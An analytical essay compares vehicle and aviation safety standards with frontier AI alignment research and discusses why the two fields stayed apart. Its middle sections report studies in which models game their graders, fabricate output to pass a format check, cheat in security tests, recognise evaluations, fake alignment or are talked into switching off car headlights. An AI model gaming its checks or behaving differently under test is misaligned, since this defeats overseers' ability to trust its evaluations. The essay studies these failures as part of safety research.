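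In *When and How Severely* (2026), Priyadershi and Frtunikj of NVIDIA used ISO 21448 to guide their tests of Alpamayo-R1. They write that automotive safety standards do not yet cover VLA planners. That is slightly too strong, because ISO/PAS 8800 applies to any safety-related AI in a production car, though it contains no detailed guidance for models like Alpamayo-R1.

Their triggering conditions were faults in the camera image. They applied eight disturbances, including fog, darkness and four strengths of random noise, to each of 1,996 recorded clips, for 15,968 tests in total. For each driving task, they looked for the strongest noise at which the average path error stayed within 15% of its value on clean images. They also measured how far the path moved whenever a disturbance changed the explanation, and grouped these shifts by size.

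| Task | Clips | Strongest noise tolerated (95% interval) | Largest path changes, as a share of cases with a changed explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping in lane | 213 | 50 (10–70) | 2.9% |
| Crossing an intersection | 344 | 70 (50–70) | 8.8% |
| Obeying a stop signal | 302 | 70 (50–70) | 11.8% |

The highest noise level tested was 70. The average limit across all tasks was 50. That would be too strict for stop signals and possibly too lax for steering around a parked car, where the limit was 30 in a sample of only seven clips. The tasks that tolerated the most noise also had more of the largest path changes. A developer who set the operational design domain by noise tolerance alone would overlook how badly the car might fail at a stop signal.

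The path moved about five times as far when the explanation changed as when it did not. It moved as far when one word changed as when the whole sentence did. A change in the explanation could therefore serve as a simple alarm. The correlation does not show that the explanation controls the path, because the noise may have altered both.

The larger gap is between these measurements and an acceptance criterion such as a maximum accident rate. The 15% limit compares the model only with itself, and at stop signals its average error on clean images was already 2.5 metres. Priyadershi and Frtunikj do not relate that error, or the size of a path change, to the chance of hitting somebody. They acknowledge that they had no data on collisions or broken traffic rules, and call the analysis exploratory. They also tested only disturbances they had thought of, so the study does not cover the unknown hazardous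 scenarios.

Other researchers start from the hazards or from the safety argument. *UniSTPA* (2025) adapts System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a hazard analysis method that Nancy Leveson developed, to end-to-end driving. Analysts use the method to find control actions that are unsafe in a particular situation, such as braking too late for a pedestrian. It suits end-to-end models fairly well because an analyst can list unsafe paths without knowing how the network produces them. Finding the cause of an unsafe path is as hard as before.

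*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* offers outlines of safety arguments, using an academic model called SimLingo as its example. Chembu and colleagues tested SimLingo among other models, and it answered 34% of their questions correctly. Even allowing for their strict marking, a safety case for SimLingo could not rely on what the model writes about the road without much better evidence.

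## What the cases share and how they compare with alignment research

Alpamayo fits the vehicle and aviation standards less well than any of the earlier cases, and the comparison in the table helps explain why. For Uber and Cruise, the table shows what the standard specifies, not what the company did.

| Case and method | Subject | Judge | Evidence | Domain | After release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
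| Uber's test car, ISO 21448 | Intended behaviour of the whole car | The developer | Hazard analysis, scenario tests, road trials | Stated roads, speeds and weather | The developer watches for new hazards |
| Cruise's robotaxi, UL 4600 | Whole car with no driver | An independent assessor, possibly in the same company | Safety case with measurable indicators | Conditions stated in the safety case | Indicators can refute claims |
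| SMIRK, AMLAS | Pedestrian detector | Project reviewers and separate testers | Argument backed by results on unseen images | One simulated road in daylight | Never released |
| Imaginary traffic-light classifier, ISO/PAS 8800 | Classifier | The developer and whoever reviews the argument | Failure rates for each condition, traceable data | Conditions from the vehicle's safety analysis | Field data, new approval after retraining |
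| ACAS Xu networks, Reluplex | Single pieces of advice | A verification program | Mathematical proof | Ranges of distance, angle and speed | Outside the proof |
| Runway guidance, EASA | Network and the system around it | The regulator | Data coverage, error bounds, tests on the aircraft's computer | Approach, light, weather and runway type | Recorded data for monitoring |
| Cruise-altitude network, FAA | Advice to the pilot | The regulator, one product at a time | Accuracy and reliability tests agreed in advance | Stated flight conditions | New evidence for each retrained version |
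| Alpamayo, ISO 21448 | Path planned from camera images | NVIDIA and outside researchers | Simulation and disturbed images | Image noise the model tolerates | Outside the tests |

### Assumptions that frontier models break

In every row, the function can be stated in a few words, such as "brake for pedestrians" or "recommend an altitude", so a tester can usually tell whether an output is wrong. This is harder for Alpamayo, because "drive the car" has no single correct answer at most moments on the road. A frontier model has no single function, and its training objective is only a stand-in for what people want from it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of training a model to predict the next word when the real goal is a product that gives accurate and helpful answers.

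Most of these cases also have a clearly defined domain. SMIRK's engineers could describe theirs in a paragraph. Each model stays frozen between updates. Frontier developers can freeze weights too, but McDermid and colleagues note that these developers work much faster and that users can adapt a model after release. For example, a customer can change what a model does by giving it new instructions or tools, without changing its weights.

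Safety engineers start from a physical hazard, such as a car failing to brake, and work back through its possible causes. This is harder when a person's decisions come between the output and the harm, as when somebody uses a model's answers to build a weapon. It is also unclear which harms should count, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a York critique of frontier safety cases (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). One influential proposal covers only catastrophes, which it defines as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a mis-stated goal becomes a hazardous event only when the harm reaches that size. ISO 26262 avoids the problem by also covering smaller harms and requiring less rigour where the risk is lower.

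If a harm such as human extinction has infinite severity, then probability multiplied by severity is infinite however small the probability. Feakins and colleagues suggest the British rule that developers should keep reducing a risk until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate, but this hardly helps, since no cost is disproportionate to an infinite harm. Developers would do better to set a limit on the probability, as the FAA does for catastrophic failures.

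The standards also rest on an unstated assumption that a component does not behave differently because it is being tested. AMLAS keeps the verification data from developers but has no similar precaution against the model itself recognizing a test. SMIRK didn't need one, because nothing in a pedestrian detector's training rewards it for distinguishing a test from a real drive.

### Where the cases differ

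Regulators and standards bodies disagree about whether to examine how developers built a component or how the finished component performs. The FAA complained that the joint aviation standard favours examining the process. Frontier safety cases favour examining performance, and Feakins and colleagues object that they mostly argue from tests of a finished model and include little about earlier decisions, such as what to leave out of the training data. They point out that an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in tests.

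This criticism is fair, but evidence about a process is only as good as people's knowledge of which processes work. Frontier developers have some of this knowledge. For example, Bengio and colleagues report that filtering training data can keep a model from learning about biological threats. But they say researchers cannot yet reliably train models to behave as intended, so a record of careful training would not show that the training had succeeded.

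In aviation, a regulator decides whether the evidence is good enough. ISO 21448 leaves this decision to the developer, and UL 4600 allows an assessor from the same company. Frontier AI is closer to the car standards. According to Bengio and colleagues, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Most of this risk management is voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of it into law. Companies also keep much of the evidence internal, so a regulator could be as badly informed as the California DMV was about Cruise.

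Only the ACAS Xu networks have proofs, while the other cases rely mainly on tests and statistics. Bengio and colleagues say that computer scientists cannot yet provide robust, quantifiable assurances that a frontier model will avoid specific harmful behaviours. Feakins and colleagues expect many quantitative methods from safety engineering, including formal proof, to work poorly on such models.

### Missing requirements and mis-stated objectives

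Despite these differences, some of the failures look alike. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) sorts accidents by where the design went wrong, and two of its categories resemble ideas in ISO 21448.

Amodei and colleagues call an objective wrong if maximising it does harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". In one of their examples, a robot rewarded only for moving a box knocks over a vase in its way. A similar test identifies an insufficiency of specification. Uber's software would not brake hard if braking could only soften a collision, and a perfect pedestrian detector would not have changed that rule. In both cases the designer left out something that mattered.

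The similarity ends when a training process optimises against the specification, because training favours whatever scores well, including behaviour that exploits a gap in the specification. Uber's code applied its rule without searching for gaps.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, gave models a set of tasks in separate files, one of which was empty. The models knew that a program would check only that every task had an answer in the right format. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the checking program and then invented a summary of a nonexistent article. Every frontier model in the study exploited its instructions at least some of the time in most of the eight settings. The UK AI Security Institute also found that every model attempted to cheat in its cybersecurity tests (*Cheating behaviour in frontier model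 evaluations*).

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The rate of exploitation rose by 32% to 170%. Part of the increase may reflect greater ability, because some of the earlier models could not get far enough in the harder tasks to exploit them.

The remedies differ too. Uber's engineers could change the braking rule, and the code then followed the new one. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models not to exploit a particular weakness, the models exploited it much less often but did not stop. In the closest vehicle case, NVIDIA rewarded Alpamayo's explanations alone, and they scored better but described the driving less accurately.

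### Leaving the domain and leaving the data

Distribution shift occurs when a system meets inputs unlike its training data. Amodei and colleagues are especially concerned about errors that nobody notices when this happens. A car runs the same risk when it leaves its operational design domain, as it would if SMIRK were switched on at night.

A system can encounter distribution shift without leaving its operational design domain (ODD), because the ODD covers only the conditions somebody wrote down, while a distribution includes everything in the data. The construction worker whom SMIRK often missed was within the ODD, but he probably looked too little like the people in the training images.

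OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a comparable failure. During limited internal use, a model trained for long-running tasks failed in ways that the pre-release tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the training, added monitoring of whole runs and then restored limited access. ISO 21448 prescribes much the same response when engineers discover an unknown hazardous scenario.

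A developer could limit how long a model runs, much as a carmaker limits speed. Listing the situations the model might encounter during a run would be far harder, because each action changes the next one, as happened with the ACAS Xu networks.

Some failures in long runs may happen even when the inputs are familiar. OpenAI notes that persistence gives a model more opportunities to take unwanted actions. If each action has a 0.1% chance of being harmful, independently of the others, a run of ten actions has a 1% chance of including a harmful one, and a run of 1,000 has a 63% chance.

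### Ordinary errors

The closest match is between a performance insufficiency and an ordinary model error. Cruise's software classified a person under the car as a side impact. Bengio and colleagues report that leading AI systems reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions, yet leading systems still have trouble counting the objects in an image. Both kinds of failure can occur without a wrong objective, and testers can measure both if they know the right answer.

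Engineers can often predict where a sensor will perform badly and concentrate their tests there. A camera performs poorly in glare, for example, and a radar can be poor at telling stationary objects from background clutter. But human ideas of difficulty are a poor guide to a frontier model's errors. A person who passes an advanced mathematics exam can almost certainly count, but a model that passes may not be able to, so testers have to check easy tasks as well.

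ISO 21448 also counts a limitation as an insufficiency only if it can contribute to hazardous behaviour, whereas benchmarks for general-purpose models usually count every wrong answer equally. Miscounting people in a holiday photograph is harmless, but the same error could be fatal if a car used the count to decide whether a crosswalk was clear.

### Tests that a model can recognise

The car industry has dealt with machines that behaved differently under test. In 2015 US regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and control their pollution fully only during the test. People wrote that code deliberately, but the safety standards compared here have no method for a learned component that acquires such behaviour in training.

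In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can recognise a test. They assembled 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked the models which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Among the closed models, each company's newest scored higher than its older ones. The results show that models can tell tests from real use when asked, but not that they do so unprompted or behave differently as a result.

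Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which models that stated they were in a test behaved much as they otherwise would, and another in which such statements made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated.

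The failure-free-miles formula shows how serious this could be. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share λ of real uses, recognises a share d of tests, and never misbehaves in a test it has recognised. Its failure rate in testing is then λ(1 − d), and the number of clean tests needed for confidence C is

n = −ln(1 − C) / (λ(1 − d))

To show with 95% confidence that λ is below one in 1,000, a developer needs about 3,000 tests if the model recognises none of them as tests, and 30,000 if it recognises 90%. If it recognises all of them, no number is enough. The developer also doesn't know d, the share of tests the model recognises. Tests can also make a model look worse than it would be in real use. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave badly in a simulation because it has detected that its actions there have no consequences.

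This could be described as another kind of distribution shift, because the tests differ from real use. EASA's statistical bounds already require test images to come from the same distribution as the images in flight, and a developer can meet that requirement with recordings of real flights. Recorded conversations would similarly help test a frontier model's everyday behaviour. But the most important tests give the model a rare opportunity to do serious harm, for example by switching off its own monitoring. Developers have to stage these situations, and the model may detect that they are staged.

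Feakins and colleagues show that a safety case can at least include deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. They treat it as a hazardous event with controls before and after release. Finding evidence that the controls work is harder. They cite work by OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research in which training reduced covert misbehaviour from over 10% to under 1%, and suggest that a developer might accept the rest as residual risk. But both figures come from tests, and if the training also made the model better at recognising tests, the real improvement was smaller than the measured one.

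### A language model in the car

McDermid and colleagues distinguish between upstream and downstream safety, which also differ in method. Upstream work tests what a model can do in general and refines the model in response, while downstream work traces how faults and shortcomings lead to harm in a particular product.

ISO 26262 allows a supplier to analyse a part without knowing which car it will go into. McDermid and colleagues found this difficult even for an electric motor, because one carmaker might fit motors to both front wheels and the rear axle while another fits one only to the rear axle. A language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

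A hypothetical voice assistant, built on a frontier model, answers the driver's questions and controls the lights, the boot and the navigation. The same output can look very different to the model's developer and to the carmaker.

| Output | Upstream concern | Concern in the car |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for making a bomb | Severe | None specific to the car |
| Command to switch off the headlights | None | Severe on an unlit road |
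| Agreement that a tired driver is fit to continue | Mild flattery | Possible fatal crash |
| Invented road closure | Factual error | Usually a detour |

Neither analysis would find all of these problems. The difference also limits Feakins and colleagues' comparison of integrity levels, such as ASIL, with the capability levels in frontier safety frameworks. A capability level applies to the model, whereas an ASIL applies to one function in one car, so the assistant could have a strict level for the headlights and none for the radio.

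McDermid and colleagues propose connecting the two kinds of analysis through "deviation classes", general ways in which models go wrong that engineers can look for in a particular product. Distribution shift is one example. If a self-driving car moves from France to Germany, engineers would ask whether the road signs differ and whether familiar signs are the same size, since size affects the distance at which the car can detect them.

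McDermid and colleagues would combine this with HAZOP, an established method that uses prompts such as "omission", "commission", "too much" and "other than". An analyst applying these prompts to the voice assistant might ask whether it could fail to pass on a tyre warning, open the boot unasked, talk through a difficult junction or navigate to the wrong town. They call their proposal speculative, partly because it is hard to say what a general-purpose model is deviating from. The proposal should work better for the voice assistant, which has a stated job.

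How much an error rate matters also depends on context. McDermid and colleagues contrast failure targets of one in a million hours with tests in which attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions succeed tens of percent of the time. Suppose that on one night drive in 10,000, a passenger tries to talk the assistant into switching off the headlights, and that 20% of these attempts succeed. The lights would then go out on one night drive in 50,000, which is far too often. But a few lines of conventional code could keep them on whenever the car is moving in the dark, whatever the model outputs.

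No such rule can check advice to a tired driver. A second language model could review it, but McDermid and colleagues warn that models trained on the same data are likely to have similar limitations, so both might give the same bad advice.

Evidence from the model developer may also stop applying once a carmaker customises the model. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which language models fine-tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed about the same. A carmaker might well want a warm-sounding assistant, and the developer's original test results would not show the increase in errors.

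McDermid and colleagues sketch a safety case with separate modules for the general-purpose model, its specific purpose and the whole system. This is a sensible division of work, provided the carmaker repeats the relevant tests after any change to the model, but it would leave out risks that several products share. If five carmakers use the same model, one bad update could affect all their cars on the same day. An authority that approves one type of car at a time could easily overlook that risk. McDermid and colleagues would have a national AI regulator look for such shared risks, while the vehicle authority handles vehicle parts such as headlights.

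## Why the two fields had little contact

McDermid and colleagues wrote that they hoped to encourage dialogue between upstream and downstream safety, which implies there had been little. The two fields' reference lists support this.

### What each field cited

The table gives an original count of the references in three documents: the AMLAS guidance by Hawkins and colleagues, EASA's *Concept Paper* (Issue 02 of its machine learning guidance), and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" by Amodei and colleagues, an early agenda for technical alignment research.

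| Document | References | Works from the other field |
|---|---|---|
| Hawkins and colleagues, 2021 | 69 | 1, "Concrete Problems" itself |
| EASA, 2024 | 34 | 0 |
| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | 170 | 3, on verifying control systems for aircraft and motorway traffic |

Hawkins and colleagues cite "Concrete Problems" in a note warning that a system judged mainly by one measure may pass and still behave in unintended ways. None of the 170 references in "Concrete Problems" is a safety standard for vehicles or aircraft, although ISO 26262 and DO-178C already existed. The only work both documents cite is a reinforcement learning textbook by Sutton and Barto.

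This is a small sample. It leaves out EASA's footnotes, includes only one alignment agenda, and can't show what people read but didn't cite. The engineers did draw on machine learning research, but they went directly to mainstream work and mostly bypassed alignment. EASA's list includes papers on generalisation bounds and on detecting unfamiliar images, and Hawkins and colleagues cite Reluplex and several tools for testing neural networks.

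Amodei and colleagues knew of some of the work on aircraft. In a short review of neighbouring communities, they praised an "impressive and successful effort" to verify aircraft collision avoidance. They added that this community had not focused much on modern machine learning, where formal verification is "often not feasible".

Some of the same questions also came up separately in the two fields. An EU checklist for trustworthy AI includes the question of whether a system has a "stop button". EASA changed this to whether a person can safely override an operation, because a button that aborts it may not suit every system. An aircraft in flight, for example, can't just stop. Amodei and colleagues had similarly noted in 2016 that a robot carrying a heavy box may do damage if it suddenly does nothing. They also cited research on keeping an agent from preventing its own shutdown, a possibility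 that EASA's question doesn't cover.

Separation of this kind is common in research. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg, 2025) mapped the literature on AI safety and on AI ethics, which deals with present harms such as social bias, and found that 83.1% of links in the network joined members of the same group. If two groups of equal size linked at random, the figure would be about 50%. The few links between safety and ethics depended on a handful of people, and removing a small number of authors or papers made the split much sharper.

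AI safety and AI ethics researchers study many of the same models and publish in much the same way, and neither group needs a regulator's approval. If the two groups have still kept apart, ordinary academic habits could also explain much of the distance between alignment researchers and engineers.

### Different systems and different meanings of "safe"

The most obvious explanation is that the two fields study different things. McDermid and colleagues date safety engineering to around 1950, when it dealt with the risks of space flight and military systems. They attribute the current global interest in the safety of general-purpose AI to the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

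Engineers assess a product's safety in the setting where people use it, but someone testing whether a language model can help build a weapon has no such setting to analyse. McDermid and colleagues give the example of the same humanoid robot in two workplaces. In a care home, it touches frail people who may move unpredictably, so engineers limit its force. In a factory, the people at risk are probably maintenance workers, and the most important measure may be a way to disable the robot before they approach.

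The difference in subject explains the recent separation better than the earlier one. "Concrete Problems" mentions self-driving cars in its first sentence, and its main example is an office-cleaning robot that might, among other hazards, put a wet mop into an electrical outlet. Amodei and colleagues said that people could usefully discuss accidents without invoking superintelligent machines. A safety engineer could have analysed their robot with existing methods, so the difference in subject can't explain why they cited no safety standards in 2016.

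Many people in AI safety have since defined their field in a way that excludes such robots. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) collects definitions that restrict it wholly or mainly to catastrophic risks from future systems. An introduction to the subject by Richard Ngo, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, starts from the worry that people might build machines much more intelligent than themselves, with goals that conflict with their own. On that definition, a pedestrian detector that misses construction workers is outside the field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that a discipline's boundaries influence what its members are expected to read and whom they work with.

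Safety also means different things in the two fields. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that alignment research confuses safety properties with system requirements. A requirement states what a system should do, while a safety property concerns the harm it must not cause, so a system can meet well-intentioned requirements and still be dangerous. For example, the software in Uber's test car withheld emergency braking for one second, as Uber intended.

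An alignment researcher could answer that Uber also wanted its car not to kill anyone, so the software failed to do what Uber intended. This is fair if "intent" includes the purpose behind an instruction. But a developer can sincerely want something that endangers other people, and a system that does exactly that is aligned without being safe. The distinction between alignment and safety is therefore worth keeping, and research that measures only whether a model follows its developer's wishes will seem incomplete to a safety engineer.

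### Methods that did not transfer

Amodei and colleagues were largely right about formal verification. Reluplex proved properties of small networks a year later, but frontier models still cannot be formally verified. Feakins and colleagues note that engineers doubted formal methods were practical even for much simpler software.

Proof is only a small part of safety engineering, though. McDermid and colleagues describe failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways each part can fail and work out how each failure would affect the whole system. Engineers also look for common causes, such as a flood that disables a pump and its backup together. An analyst can ask what happens when a network's output is wrong without understanding every weight in it. Looking for common causes would also help a developer who relies on a filter to catch whatever a model fails to refuse, because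 one cleverly worded request might get past both the model and the filter. The limits of formal proof therefore can't explain why alignment researchers made so little use of the rest of safety engineering.

Alignment research had less to offer engineers at first. In "Concrete Problems", Amodei and colleagues concentrated on reinforcement learning because they expected it to become more important, while AMLAS is mainly for supervised learning. One of the paper's five problems, safe exploration, is about an agent that might do damage while it experiments, but a frozen pedestrian detector never experiments. Another, reward hacking, requires a system that can find ways to score well without doing the task.

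Distribution shift was directly relevant, however, because EASA's statistical bounds hold only if the images in flight come from the same distribution as the test images. Amodei and colleagues had described that condition as hard to check and rare in practice. They also discussed "unsupervised risk estimation", estimating how often a model is wrong on new, unlabelled data. Some of these methods assume that certain errors are independent, and others that the errors follow a known distribution. The methods would not have solved EASA's problem, but they address the situation in which its bounds no longer hold.

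### Approval authorities and liability

Engineers who build cars and aircraft usually have to satisfy someone outside their team. According to McDermid and colleagues, developers in many sectors start a safety case early, revise it throughout the product's life and use it in a final independent check before a regulator approves the product. The scrutiny generally becomes more independent as the possible harm increases. Researchers who want to help these developers therefore work on evidence that a regulator would accept, rather than studying models that deceive their trainers, which would not help a developer get a product such as a runway camera approved.

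Alignment researchers had no approval authority to write for. After international summits in Britain and South Korea, 16 developers of general-purpose models agreed to publish safety frameworks, but each company writes its own. Feakins and colleagues consider the lack of agreed safety requirements one of the biggest obstacles to frontier safety cases. Developers in other industries can derive such requirements from regulations and standards.

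Liability probably pushes engineers in the same direction, although there is little direct evidence of this. A manufacturer sued after a crash will want to show that it followed accepted practice, and a published standard is better evidence of that than a speculative preprint. Alignment researchers who study a hypothetical future system have no comparable reason to follow a standard.

These pressures influence which problems people choose, but they don't stop anyone from reading the other field's work. Hawkins and colleagues work at a university and could have cited more alignment research without a regulator's permission. UL 4600 is voluntary, and American manufacturers certify their own cars. Alignment researchers had no regulator, so they had to find some way of deciding when a model was safe enough, which gave them a reason to look at older industries. They did so only after companies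 had begun to promise safety frameworks.

### Vehicles and aircraft under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, leaves vehicles and aircraft mostly to their own regulators. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that needs third-party assessment under one of the laws listed in Annex I. High-risk AI in products covered by Section A of the annex, such as toys, lifts and medical devices, has to meet the Act's requirements directly. Section B lists the laws on motor vehicles, civil aviation, railways and marine equipment.

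Article 2(2) exempts high-risk AI under the laws in Section B from most of the Act. As adopted in 2024, it kept Article 6(1), Articles 102 to 109, Article 112 on reviews of the Act, and a conditional rule on regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials. Articles 102 to 109 amend the older laws so that the European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes detailed rules for AI safety components in these products. Those requirements cover risk management, data quality, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

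A carmaker with a learned braking system seeks approval from a vehicle approval authority, and a manufacturer of runway guidance seeks it from EASA. Developers of general-purpose models have duties under a different chapter of the EU AI Act, and the Commission's AI Office supervises those duties. If a carmaker builds a voice assistant on a frontier model, the AI Office oversees the model and the vehicle approval authority oversees the car.

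The fields had grown apart long before 2024, so the Act can't have caused the separation. It could prolong the separation, since engineers and model developers prepare evidence for different officials. But it also brings ideas from one field into the other. In its concept paper, EASA described aviation law as one of several "sectorial frameworks" under the Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act, and expected the two sets of rules to affect each other.

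The same paper answers each question in the EU checklist that includes the stop button. Several of the questions are better suited to chatbots, such as whether a system might create human attachment, encourage addiction or manipulate its users. EASA answers that systems with that potential are not acceptable in aviation at present. This rule is sensible for a cockpit, but it gives aviation engineers little reason to study the behaviour that worries people who work on chatbots.

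### The price and pace of standards

Alignment researchers usually publish free preprints, while many standards, including ISO/PAS 8800, cost money. A student may well decide not to buy a document that might be irrelevant, though companies that train frontier models could easily afford it. Outsiders also rarely see a standards committee's drafts.

AMLAS and EASA's guidance are free, so alignment researchers could have read them. Cost is an even weaker explanation for why engineers had little contact with alignment research, because alignment papers were free and engineers were used to reading preprints. Hawkins and colleagues cite six preprints, including "Concrete Problems".

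Speed is a better explanation, because a company that plans to release a model next month can't wait for a committee to resolve 1,800 comments on a standard. The joint aviation committee began work three years before ChatGPT appeared, and its standard is still a draft. McDermid and colleagues acknowledge that engineers are finding it hard to adapt their methods to AI quickly enough.

But a slowly written standard can still contain a lasting method. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues, and alignment researchers took them up almost 60 years later. The slow pace of committees explains why the standards contain so little about frontier models, but not why alignment researchers took so long to notice the older methods.

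### Describing AI as an agent

Some engineers distrust the language of alignment research. The FAA tells people not to personify AI, and an engineer who agrees may be put off by papers about models that "scheme" or "deceive". The distrust is reasonable, because such words can suggest that researchers have found an intention when they have only observed an output.

Differences in vocabulary seem to be a minor cause of the separation. EASA is comfortable describing AI as a teammate. It calls its second level of AI "human-AI teaming" and defines "shared situation awareness" as an understanding that people and AI systems reach together. Yet its reference list contains no alignment research, such as studies of whether an AI might work against its users. Differences in the systems the two fields study and the audiences for their evidence explain more, along with the usual tendency of researchers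 to read their own field.

### Workshops and shared authors

The two fields always had some contact. Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox wrote about safety engineering for advanced AI in 2013, and Salay and colleagues applied "Concrete Problems" to cars in 2017. Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite 13 works that connect AI safety with safety engineering, most of them from 2018 or later.

From 2019, both groups could meet at workshops at large AI conferences, such as SafeAI at the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) reports that AI safety still had no conference of its own, though workshops and panels on it had become regular events at AAAI and other large meetings. Engineers who wanted to meet alignment researchers therefore had to go to machine learning conferences.

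Five of the six people who wrote York's AMLAS guidance presented their argument patterns for machine learning at the SafeAI workshop in 2020. The guidance they published a year later still cited only one alignment work. One workshop paper is weak evidence, but it suggests that attending the same workshop as alignment researchers did not quickly change what people read.

Contact has grown since then. John McDermid was one of many people who helped write the first International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio led. In 2026, Feakins and colleagues presented their critique of frontier safety cases at the second conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which gave the AI safety field its own meeting where safety engineers could present their work.

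### Safety cases for frontier models

The clearest borrowing began in 2024, when Joshua Clymer and others proposed safety cases for advanced AI, as did Marie Buhl and others. Both groups pointed to the use of safety cases in established industries. The UK AI Security Institute made safety cases a research topic that year. Its researchers have since published a template for arguing that a model can't carry out serious cyberattacks, and a sketch of a safety case for "AI control", which aims to prevent harm even if a model is trying to cause it. Anthropic and Google DeepMind included safety cases in their safety frameworks.

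Some of the meaning changed as ideas moved between the fields. McDermid and colleagues examined a version of Google DeepMind's framework that called for a safety case to keep the number of incidents below a set level. They found this puzzling, because any number above zero seems too high for harms as severe as a biological attack. They suggested instead counting how often a safeguard has to act. Several safeguards would then have to fail before anyone was hurt. This measure resembles the safety performance indicators in UL 4600.

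Feakins and colleagues argue that the use of safety cases in aviation and nuclear power justifies using them for frontier AI only if the new cases keep the methods that made the old ones useful. In their view, most keep the name and the basic idea but leave out the through-life method, in which developers begin the case at the start of development and revise it until they retire the system. Clymer and others, for example, focus on whether a finished model is safe to deploy during a particular period, although they say their framework could be adapted to training decisions.

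They also find smaller misunderstandings. In one template, evidence directly supports the claim that a model poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, without an argument explaining why the evidence is sufficient. Clymer and others recommend reviewing "risk cases" alongside safety cases. Safety engineers had originally proposed risk cases to replace safety cases, and Britain's Ministry of Defence had considered and rejected them.

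The misunderstandings then spread to another group of AI researchers. Bowen and others rejected safety cases, arguing that a developer needs to present only one compelling argument and can then stop testing. Feakins and colleagues reply that the Ministry of Defence, whose standard the group cited, expects a system to be reassessed for as long as it is in service. They suggest that Bowen and others may have judged the method by its frontier version.

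The alignment researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected that safety cases harm people's reasoning, and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Nancy Leveson had made a similar objection in 2011, and safety engineers had debated it for years. Feakins and colleagues can't tell whether Greenblatt was drawing on that debate or reached the objection independently.

Feakins and colleagues' criticism about timing is convincing. A developer who first writes a safety case just before release can still add filters or restrict access, but can't change the training data without starting again. Benjamin Hilton and others implied that arguments about a company's culture matter only for less capable systems. Feakins and colleagues rightly argue that these arguments matter more for powerful systems, because a powerful system that nobody fully understands depends more on the people in charge of it.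 Uber's lack of a safety division and Cruise's conduct after its crash support this view.

Other parts of the critique go too far. Feakins and colleagues themselves report that alignment researchers adopted the notation and the idea of a structured argument, yet they say that the appeal to older industries fails if no relevant technique carries over. Unlike DO-178C's list of objectives, even a safety case written just before release requires a developer to state its reasoning where others can challenge it.

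They also object to Hilton's idea of a separate "pretraining safety case", because decisions at one stage of development affect the others. Yet AMLAS, from the same university, has separate argument patterns for data, learning and verification. Dividing a safety case does no harm if somebody is responsible for combining the parts.

### Hazards without a bounded context

Frontier developers can reasonably reply to the engineers that a carmaker can begin with hazards because it knows what a car is for and where people will drive it. Nobody can list every use of a general-purpose model, so its developer cannot list every hazard. Feakins and colleagues accept that it is unclear which hazardous events a frontier safety case should include.

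McDermid and colleagues argue that an engineer can't assess the benefit or risk of a model's capability without knowing the application. Their example, from Google DeepMind's framework, is the ability of a model to acquire resources and run more copies of itself. A model might use that ability to cause many kinds of harm, but it might also use it to look for early signs of cancer or produce pictures of cats. McDermid and colleagues find it unsurprising, given how general the technology is, that model developers concentrate on capabilities.

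The reply justifies an incomplete list of hazards. It doesn't justify waiting until release to begin the analysis. Feakins and colleagues show this with the risk that a model helps somebody make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon:

1. The risk comes from weapons-related information in the training data, and the developer can't remove all of it because there is too much data.
2. The developer uses human feedback to train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but some still succeed.
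3. The developer adds deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about written safety rules before it answers.
4. Somebody with the authority to do so decides whether to accept the remaining risk, along with side effects such as a more flattering model.

These decisions belong to different stages of development, and none required an operational design domain. The steps record who accepted the remaining risk and why, but they don't show that the risk is small enough.

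A bounded context helps a developer argue that the list of hazards is complete. SMIRK's engineers could leave out icy roads because the road they designed for was never icy. Even so, the difference between cars and frontier models is one of degree. Hawkins and colleagues say that a complete set of safety requirements is very hard to write for any system in an open environment, and ISO 21448 has a category for unknown hazardous scenarios. Frontier developers can also narrow the context somewhat by limiting who may use a model and which tools it can operate. A safety case for a model that only answers questions from a company's own staff could cover far fewer hazards than one for a public agent with internet access.

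### Whether AI safety is a branch of engineering

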